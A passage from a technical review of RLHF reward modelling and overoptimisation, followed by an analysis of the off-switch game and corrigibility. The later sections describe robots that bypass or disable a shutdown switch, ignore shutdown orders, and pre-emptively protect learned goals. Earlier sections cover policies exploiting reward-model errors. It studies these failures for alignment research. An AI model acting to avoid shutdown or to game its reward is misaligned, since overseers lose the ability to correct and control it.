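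These results come from one simulated task, one small model and one judge. Shi and colleagues did not test whether such feedback can also make a model underestimate risk, which would usually be the more dangerous error. Their remedy requires knowing the judge's rule, which developers don't know when the judges are people.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found experimentally that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who thinks a self-driving car never makes mistakes may prefer a short route along a cliff, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff. The paper also proves that if a person's estimate of the value of one action is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards.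 With γ = 0.99, the loss could be as large as 100δ. The theorem assumes noiseless preferences between single steps and only one wrong estimate.

### Measuring the calibration of reward models

Few studies have measured how well reward models are calibrated. Thies and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four. They converted the four scores into probabilities and calculated the ECE. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic replies, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small mistake can make a whole reply wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

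Some of the correlation may come from how ECE is calculated. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one reply and its accuracy is a, its ECE over the four replies is about (1 − a)/2. Accuracy therefore almost entirely determines ECE among very overconfident models. ECE is about 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%.

The formula in the paper's appendix for converting scores to probabilities divides each raw score by the sum of the four, but the Bradley-Terry model requires the exponentials of the scores. Under the printed formula, adding the same constant to all four scores would change the probabilities, which doesn't happen in the Bradley-Terry model. If the calculations followed that formula, the ECE values don't measure the calibration of the models' Bradley-Terry probabilities. The benchmark also has a single correct reply for each prompt, so it can't test whether 73% of people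 agree when a model predicts that they will.

Calibration tests on human comparisons can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated if the test data always list the preferred reply first. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of people will prefer one reply in each pair. The model then gives the first reply 70% in seven cases out of ten and 30% in the other three, but the recorded outcome is always "first", so its ECE is 0.42.

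*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred option second, so its charts cover only half of the probability scale. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, avoids this by including every pair in both orders.

The methods in *RewardUQ* give each reward a margin of error to account for limited training data. A common method trains several small reward models on top of the same language model and uses the spread of their scores as the margin. The largest and smallest plausible differences between two replies' rewards then give upper and lower limits for the preference probability. In the tests, the language model's size and initialization mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models and would probably have done better with models already tuned to score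 replies.

### Ensembles that match the share of people who agree

More data should shrink those margins, but it doesn't reduce disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents that disagreement with an ensemble of reward functions, each of which ranks replies in its own way. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of members that rank A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. The error ε is the average squared difference between the two shares.

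A small ensemble can be enough. An ensemble that copies the preferences of k people drawn at random would have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 members that is 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of members proportional to 1/ε is always enough to keep the error within ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even with one prompt and exact knowledge of everyone's votes, so it is probably infeasible for large problems. Many different ensembles also fit the same votes, so the members need not correspond to real groups of people.

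In practice, the method adds one reward model at a time, trains each to correct the remaining error, and then readjusts the weights. The tests used four datasets with several judgements per pair, though in one dataset the scores came from models instead of people. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower squared error than any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

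That comparison uses a weak baseline. A deterministic reward counts as predicting 100% for whichever reply it ranks higher, so if 70% of people prefer A, its squared error is at least 0.09. A single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 70% has no error on that pair. A stronger argument for the ensemble is that training a separate policy for each member can preserve minority preferences, whereas a policy trained hard on one reward will mostly give the reply that the reward ranks highest.

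A calibrated ensemble could still contain a member with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on the total weight of such members, but the limit is loose when people disagree a lot. In HelpSteer2, one of their datasets, 26% of annotators on average disagree with the majority. At that level of disagreement, with ε = 0.01, members that contradict 90% of people's judgements could hold up to 82% of the weight under the theorem.

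### Comparisons that an algorithm selects and a model judges

Human judgements are expensive, so developers also ask language models to judge, and use active learning to select the most informative comparisons. A judge whose errors cancel out on one mix of comparisons can still bias the reward on another, and Du and colleagues give a formula for the effect. For each comparison, let δ be the judge's probability minus the share of people who agree, and let x be the difference between the two replies in some feature, such as length. The judge's effect on the reward for that feature depends on the average of δx. If ω is the density ratio between the new mix of comparisons and the old one, then

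new average of δx = old average of δx + old average of (ω − 1)δx.

Calibration requires δ to average zero among old comparisons with the same judge probability, but it doesn't constrain the last term. For example, the judge that overrates longer replies by 10 points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 on history questions might always give the longer reply a 60% chance. If 80% of the new comparisons are about coding, people would prefer the longer reply 54% of the time. That is a lead of 0.16, but the judge's answers imply a lead of 0.41.

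Du and colleagues' method estimates people's reward and the judge's bias together, partly from human judgements. It avoids comparisons on which a change in people's preferences would look the same as a change in the judge's bias, because these reveal little about what people want. The method cut regret by 29.1% on Chatbot Arena, but the practical benefit may be small, since it predicted human choices with 58.27% accuracy, against 58.21% for the matched method, which doesn't avoid such comparisons. The regret was also measured against a reward fitted to other human choices, because the true reward is unknown.

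Biased judges were still useful, since regret was about nine times as high with only the 32 to 512 new human judgements as with the full method. But the method needs earlier data to learn how the judge is biased. In a simulation with little such data, it did worse than the matched method, and it did better only when the earlier sample was about twice as large as the new one.

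## Optimising a policy against a learned reward

Developers fit a reward model to one distribution of replies, then use it to train a policy that produces a different one. The reward model can be accurate on the first distribution and badly wrong on the second. In a 2025 LessWrong post, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues call it an error-regret mismatch when the reward model has a low average error on its training data but the policy that maximises its reward has high regret.

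### Large errors on rare replies

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a dangerous request by refusing, which has a true reward of 1, or by helping, which has a true reward of 0. Only 0.1% of the responses in the training data help. The reward model correctly gives refusing a 1, but it gives helping 1.01. Its average error is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1.01 ≈ 0.001,

yet a policy that maximises this reward always helps. Its regret is 1, the highest possible.

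If helping were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 1. In general, if helping has a small probability δ in the data, a reward model can rank the two responses wrongly with an average error barely above δ, and only an average error below δ rules this out.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version. If every possible reply has some probability in the data, a small enough average error keeps regret below any chosen level L. For a single prompt, it is enough that

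average error < L · p / √2,

where p is the probability of the rarest reply, and the error and the regret are both fractions of their full range. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2. With a million possible replies, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 10% would take an average error below 0.00000007. A chatbot has vastly more possible replies than that.

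Collecting different data doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot can write the same harmful answer in many styles, for example in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 1,000 such styles, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, whatever the developers collect. An average error of slightly over 0.001 in the learned reward therefore doesn't rule out that the optimised policy will give the harmful answer in that style.

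The KL penalty doesn't remove the danger. With β = 0.1, the policy will help 99% of the time if the learned reward for helping is ahead of the reward for refusing by

0.1 · ln(99(1 − δ)/δ).

This lead is 1.15 when δ is one in a thousand and 1.84 when it is one in a million. The rarer response needs a somewhat larger overestimate, but the average error falls from about 0.002 to 0.000003. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty can have high regret whenever, for each prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition.

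These worst-case theorems show that a dangerous reward model could pass an accuracy test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they consider their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

### When a limit on the density ratio restores the guarantee

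The guarantee returns if training can't make any reply much more common than it was in the data. If the density ratio is at most R, an average error of ε on the data becomes at most Rε on the policy's replies. Now compare the policy that has the highest learned reward within this limit with the one that has the highest true reward within it. Switching from true to learned reward and back costs at most Rε each time, so

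regret ≤ 2Rε.

In the chatbot example with R = 10, the policy can help at most 1% of the time. The bound on regret is 0.02, and the actual regret is 0.01. But the limit also applies to good replies, so if the best reply makes up 0.1% of the data, the policy can give it at most 1% of the time.

A limit on the average density ratio is enough if the measure of error gives more weight to large mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the reward model's root-mean-square error ε₂ and a coverage coefficient C, which is the density ratio averaged over a policy's own replies. The average error under that policy is at most √C · ε₂. They also prove that, for any method, the worst-case loss is at least √C · ε₂ / 4, where C now describes the good policy used for comparison. If the best reply has a 1% chance under the reference policy, C is 100 and this lower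 bound is 2.5 times ε₂.

### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of the density ratio. Whether that is enough depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

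Their construction takes all outputs with a reward above some high threshold t, raises their total probability to c/t, and scales down everything else. Since these outputs are each worth more than t, they add about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / original probability of exceeding t ).

The table shows the cost of adding at least 10 points to the average reward in this way.

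| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if it was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time. If utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can't change average utility much, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error. Some policies can therefore reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no more utility than the base model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

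The light-tailed case is much better. If utility has no upper limit, and utility and error are light-tailed and independent, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the policy's average utility grow without limit. Independence matters here. Suppose utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is zero except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. Almost all of the highest scores then come from outputs with middling utility, so selecting harder never raises average utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

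Other policies also score well, so training may not find the ones that exploit the tail. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both reward and divergence grow. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when developers hold the divergence fixed.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. For Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The result for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high rewards, but the best one scored only 1.9 points above average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search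 covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

Later work doesn't overturn this finding. Zhang, Li and colleagues say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a small model to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with strings of tokens that needn't make sense. When they trained it with a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution. But such a tail can still be light in Kwa and colleagues' sense, and their theorem concerns the base model's outputs, not those of a policy trained to attack the reward model.

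*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found large differences between prompts. However, its rewards have a maximum, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum, so its result can't show whether enormous errors occur.

Light tails haven't prevented overoptimisation. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training against small reward models eventually lowered the true reward even as the learned reward kept rising. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they measured overoptimisation as the gap between the scores of the optimised reward model and a held-out reference model. Kwa and colleagues think overoptimisation probably still occurs because error and utility aren't independent.

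Small, bounded errors in the learned reward can make a policy worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose the weights are 80% and 20%, and the policy starts out choosing equally between two replies. People accept the first reply 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, but only the second has the spurious feature. The learned rewards are then 0.48 and 0.52, so training favours the second reply. The acceptance rate falls from 50% to 48% with β = 0.1, and to 40% with β = 0.01.

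Utility can even fall faster when the error has a lighter tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs such a case, in which larger errors go with lower utility.

### How far each method lets an error grow

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes KL divergence as the standard way to restrain the policy in most RLHF implementations. The main alternatives are best-of-n sampling and a chi-squared penalty on the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. Rewards in the table are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, and the last column omits constants and logarithms.

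| Method | How a reply's weight depends on its reward r | Largest density ratio | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Only through its rank | n | C/n + √n · ε₂ |
| KL penalty | Grows as exp(r/β) | e^(1/β), or 22,000 at β = 0.1 | Can be much worse than √C · ε₂ |
| Chi-squared penalty | Grows in a straight line above a cut-off | 1 + 1/β, or 11 at β = 0.1 | √C · ε₂ with the best β |

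The same β doesn't make the chi-squared and KL penalties equally strong, but the two behave very differently as β shrinks. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the largest ratio to 21 for chi-squared and to about 485 million for KL.

For best-of-n, the first term of the bound falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a bad reply with an inflated score. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that even the best n leaves a loss proportional to ε₂^(2/3) in the worst case. Making the reward model eight times as accurate therefore reduces the loss only by a factor of four, compared with a factor of eight under a chi-squared penalty. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the chi-squared penalty if the good policy's density ratio is limited for every reply, not just on average.

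They also provide an algorithm that applies the chi-squared penalty by sampling, without retraining the model. For a fixed β, drawing more samples never takes the algorithm below its guaranteed performance. Choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε₂, which developers usually don't know. On GSM8K, the school mathematics questions, accuracy under best-of-n first rose and then fell as n increased, while the algorithm's accuracy didn't fall.

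In tests by Hsu and colleagues on mathematics and exam questions, with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-n typically peaked and then declined, but the chi-squared method's caution made it stop improving early. Their own method moves between a KL-style and a chi-squared-style rule according to the estimated tail for each prompt, and reached higher peaks than the chi-squared method. Its tail estimates can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

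Best-of-n keeps the average learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards with no maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove this for tails that fall roughly as exp(−t^θ), where the average grows at most as (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the bound about ninefold. They prove a similar result for a limit on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL at order 1 and a logarithm of chi-squared at order 2. But these theorems don't bound the loss of utility. Kwa and colleagues show that choosing only outputs whose learned reward exceeds a very high threshold, which is close to best-of-n with a huge n, brings average utility back to the base model's level if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

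Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They made the learned rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. This preserves the order of all replies, so best-of-n would have made the same choices. Under a KL penalty, however, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. Even a reward model that ranks replies perfectly can therefore mislead a policy trained on the size of its rewards. The Rényi penalties were also stricter, because the experiment used the same β for both and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence. This makes the comparison between penalties less clear.

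Limiting distance may also be the wrong kind of constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead models which replies the reward model's training data cover. This method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which the KL penalty failed.

### Pessimism and ensembles

Another defence is pessimism, which lowers the reward of a reply when the reward model is uncertain about it. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), each reply gets a distribution of possible rewards, and one way to derive the deduction is to assume that this distribution may be wrong in an unfavourable direction. If the distribution is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this approach gives an effective reward of

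m − s² / (2τ),

where a smaller τ means more caution. With τ = 1, a reply estimated at 1.2 ± 0.8 gets 0.88 and loses to one estimated at 1.0 ± 0.2, which gets 0.98.

A simple form of pessimism is to use the lowest reward that any member of an ensemble of reward models gives, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles often reduced overoptimisation in earlier experiments, especially when their members already differed before being tuned as reward models. But members that share data, architecture or preference signals can share errors.

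Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging ten members reduces the typical error from 0.22 to 0.12, but adding more members cannot bring it below 0.1. The spread between members reflects only the independent part. If all ten overrate the answer with cat emojis by the same amount, the spread is zero and a pessimistic penalty based on it deducts nothing. Training a policy hard on the ensemble will push it towards such replies.

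Pessimism can instead depend on how unfamiliar a reply is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that such a penalty improves on best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting that isn't meant as a realistic model of language.

### How much average utility RLHF can lose

In the results so far, the goal is to maximise a single true reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well RLHF serves users who want different things. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, users could get five times as much utility on average.

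In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring reply A to reply B with probability

σ( k · (utility of A − utility of B) ).

The larger k is, the more reliably users pick the reply they like better. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2 in some cases.

For example, let k = 10, and suppose that 1% of users get a utility of 1 from reply A while everyone else gets nothing from it. There are also 99 other replies, each worth 0.002 to everyone. The 1% almost always choose A, and the other users choose it slightly less than half the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other reply. A is therefore indistinguishable from the other replies in the votes, although its average utility of 0.01 is five times theirs.

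Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about k and at most proportional to k². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k, and it is unbounded if the two replies in each comparison are drawn from a correlated distribution. Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback keeps the distortion at about k/2 in all these settings. This method trains the policy to do as well as possible in comparisons against the strongest rival policy within the same KL limit.

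*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the replies in the preference data and those of the reference policy. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second refines the first more than it opposes it. It studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which are fitted rewards kept within set limits. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to k · B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between the two distributions of replies. Raising the largest ratio from 10 to 1,000 therefore only triples B. If the distributions match, the distortion is proportional to k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

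*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The loss can be large even in the best case, because with k = 10 and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee much more than a fifth of the achievable utility. But developers can control the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model on a public collection of comparisons. If they had instead collected comparisons of replies from the model they were about to optimise, there would have been no mismatch at the start of training.

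## Deferring to a human who holds the off switch

RLHF trains a policy to maximise one learned reward, and nothing in the training objective makes it treat that reward as uncertain. An assistance game is an alternative design in which a machine serves a human, treats the true reward as unknown, and uses people's behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that under certain conditions such a machine has an incentive to let the human switch it off.

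### The game and its theorem

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. The table gives the human's payoff, which is also the robot's.

| Robot's move | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Ask, meaning announce the action and wait | U | 0 |
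| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows the action. The robot's incentive to ask is the average value of asking minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so asking yields max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0.

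The theorem is a case of the general result that getting free information before a decision can't lower the expected payoff. Here the human's choice reveals the sign of U, which is all the robot needs to know. If the switch were pressed at random, a press would reveal nothing about U, and the robot would have no reason to keep the switch working.

The proof requires a robot that maximises expected utility and a human who chooses correctly, but it doesn't require the robot's probabilities to be calibrated. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

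### Too little spread

Calibration affects the size of the incentive. When the action looks good on average, Δ is the average loss that the human would prevent:

Δ = P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0].

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 2, it assigns a 31% chance to the action being harmful, and Δ is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance is 2% and Δ is about 0.004. With a standard deviation of 0.25, Δ is about 0.000002. Δ never reaches zero, so overconfidence alone can't make the robot bypass a rational human as long as asking has no downside.

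This changes if asking reduces the payoff even slightly, perhaps because the human takes time to reply. If the reduction is 0.01, the robot asks only when its standard deviation is above about 0.58. Suppose the standard deviation should be 2 but the robot uses 0.5. It then acts without asking and loses 0.39 per decision on average.

As in the allow-or-block case, the regret is never larger than the error in the robot's estimate, which here is an estimate of the preventable loss. But a tiny error in a probability can produce a large error in that estimate. For example, suppose an action gains 1, except for a 1-in-2,000 chance of a disaster that loses 1,000. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.5. A robot that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million estimates the preventable loss at 0.001 and doesn't ask. It loses an average of 0.49 per decision, though its probability is off by only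 0.05 percentage points.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 0.5, the human stops 88% of actions that would cost 1, but also 12% of actions that would gain 1. Even when asking is free, a robot with a normal belief of mean m and standard deviation s now gains by asking only if

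β < s² / (2|m|).

When m is positive, the robot believes the action is exp(2mu/s²) times as likely to be worth +u as −u. If the human presses the switch, the odds shift towards −u by a factor of exp(u/β). Asking is worthwhile if the human's evidence outweighs the robot's belief, which happens when 1/β is greater than 2m/s². Halving the standard deviation s therefore means the human must be four times as reliable, as measured by 1/β, for the robot to ask.

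| Robot's standard deviation (mean 1) | Δ, rational human | Δ, human with β = 0.5 | Robot asks if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.125 |

So overconfidence can reverse the robot's choice about whether to ask, even when asking carries no penalty. If the standard deviation should be 2 but the robot uses 0.5, it expects to lose 0.10 by asking this human, when asking would gain 0.33.

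A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when the variance of its belief equalled that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

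Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the particular formula for mistakes. In their analysis the robot needs five numbers: the probability that U is at least 0, the average of U in the good cases and in the bad ones, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each. Asking beats acting when

P(bad) · P(human stops it) · average harm > P(good) · P(human stops it) · average benefit,

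where each chance that the human stops the action is for that kind of case.

The five numbers are enough only if, among the good cases and among the bad ones, the human's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the stakes. The human with β = 0.5 doesn't meet this condition, because most of their mistakes are about actions that hardly matter. With a standard deviation of 2, the five-number formula puts the gain from asking at 0.20, but the true gain is 0.33. A robot using the formula would ask this human too rarely.

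### Robots that learn from comparisons

In the original game, the robot's belief about U is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn it. The human first sends a message comparing options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot fits a distribution over the human's utility function to these comparisons, then decides whether to act, ask or do nothing.

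The main results also hold here. A robot that is uncertain about the utility does best by asking a rational human. A robot that is certain never gains by asking a human who makes mistakes, and if communicating itself lowers utility, it won't ask a rational human either.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only the single most probable utility function never asked the human. Three methods that kept a distribution did ask, and they made similar decisions even though two of them only approximated the correct posterior. A rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none, at least when the robot started with the right prior. An ordinary reward model also gives each reply only a single score, so a robot that used one in this game would never ask.

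### A wrong model of how the human decides

A robot can have the right uncertainty about U and still misjudge the human. If its belief about U has a mean and standard deviation of 1, it asks the human when it believes β is below 0.5. If β is actually 0.25 but the robot believes it is 1, the robot acts without asking and loses about 0.06 per decision. In the opposite case, it defers to someone whose mistakes do more harm than good.

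*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) suggests a partial protection. It studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The human gives each possible order with probability proportional to exp(value/β), so these probabilities depend only on the ratio of value to β. If the robot believes β is twice its true size, its maximum-likelihood estimate of every value doubles, and the same action still has the highest estimated value.

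A Bayesian robot doesn't have this protection. It has a prior over how large the values are likely to be, so it gives less weight to orders from a human it considers unreliable. The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as likely to obey the human's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's values. This is consistent with the signalling result, in which a robot with a single estimate never asked, because here the human gives an order whether or not the robot asks.

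The human may also know less than the AI, and a rational but uninformed human can stop a good action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds private information to the game. In this version, more communication never lowers the two sides' expected payoff when both play optimally, but limited communication can make the AI defer less than it would with none.

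### A prior that excludes the true values

Spreading probability more widely doesn't help if it is spread over the wrong possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an example of a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal version of an assistance game. In the example, the human has one of two possible tastes, each with probability 50%. A risky action is worth 2 under one taste and −50 under the other, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of robots, a sign error turns the −50 into +54.

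A faulty robot has the correct probabilities for the two tastes, but it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. It takes that action whatever the human says. The payoff is −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game had the maximum payoff of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

The robot's belief about the risky action's value has a standard deviation of 26, so the robot is hardly overconfident in the usual sense. But it gives no probability to values below 0, so it sees no loss for the human to prevent. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because evidence never raises a probability that starts at zero. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure as the sign error.

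Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The robot always obeys a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one, and the game is worth nothing.
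- **A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down.** The robot leaves the button alone if avoiding it has even a slight cost, but avoids it if doing so brings a slight gain, for instance because the button's parts are useful elsewhere.

Carey concludes that shutdown should rely on a small module that engineers can verify, because it is unrealistic to expect a correct prior over everything that might matter. Some later proposals also avoid relying on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) secures deference with a small, fixed set of utility functions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an arbitrary goal so that the AI accepts updates to it. It also points out that the off-switch theorem assumes an AI that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem.

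A less drastic error is to leave out something people care about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the human's values depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model lacked some of these features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still did better than the robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

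They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any values it can represent would explain each order. Unless it can explain nearly all of them, it keeps obeying. The test improved results for robots with missing features and, in the long run, did not worsen results for robots with no missing features.

Carey describes an error that such a test misses. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the robot predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. It then carries out the bad one forever, so if the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

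Nayebi (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that assistance games also tend to assume that the human and the machine start from the same prior. Nayebi proves that idealised agents can reach a common prior by exchanging messages, but the upper bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. Benavoli and colleagues also assume a shared prior, which they call unlikely in real applications. They leave open how their results depend on the prior and whether designers could choose one that favours deference.

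### A robot that has finished learning

As the robot learns what the human wants, its uncertainty shrinks and so does its incentive to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that a capable robot can refuse to be switched off even before it has learned everything, then find out what it still needs to know and act on the result.

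Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their theorem that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They say that with other sources, the robot may prefer to disable the switch, learn more about U and then decide. When the robot's belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the human has β = 0.5, asking the human yields 1.33 on average. Finding out U for itself would yield 1.40, so the robot would disable the switch whenever learning U reduced that yield by less than about 0.06. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference depends on the available sources of information as well as on calibration.

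If the robot learns the true U, disabling the switch does no harm in this game, because the robot will then do what a perfectly rational human would have allowed. The objection matters when the robot learns the wrong U. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) is a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. It illustrates the problem with a robot that considers only three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Asking people for their favourite colour helps the robot choose between the theories, but no answer leads it to anything people actually want.

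Russell replied that a robot could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave every other goal zero probability, which designers should avoid. He also argued that the robot would still ask permission before continuing to observe, unless it was sure that observing was harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't need to be certain. It stops learning when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, and then maximises the average of the goals that remain. It can foresee this and protect itself in advance.

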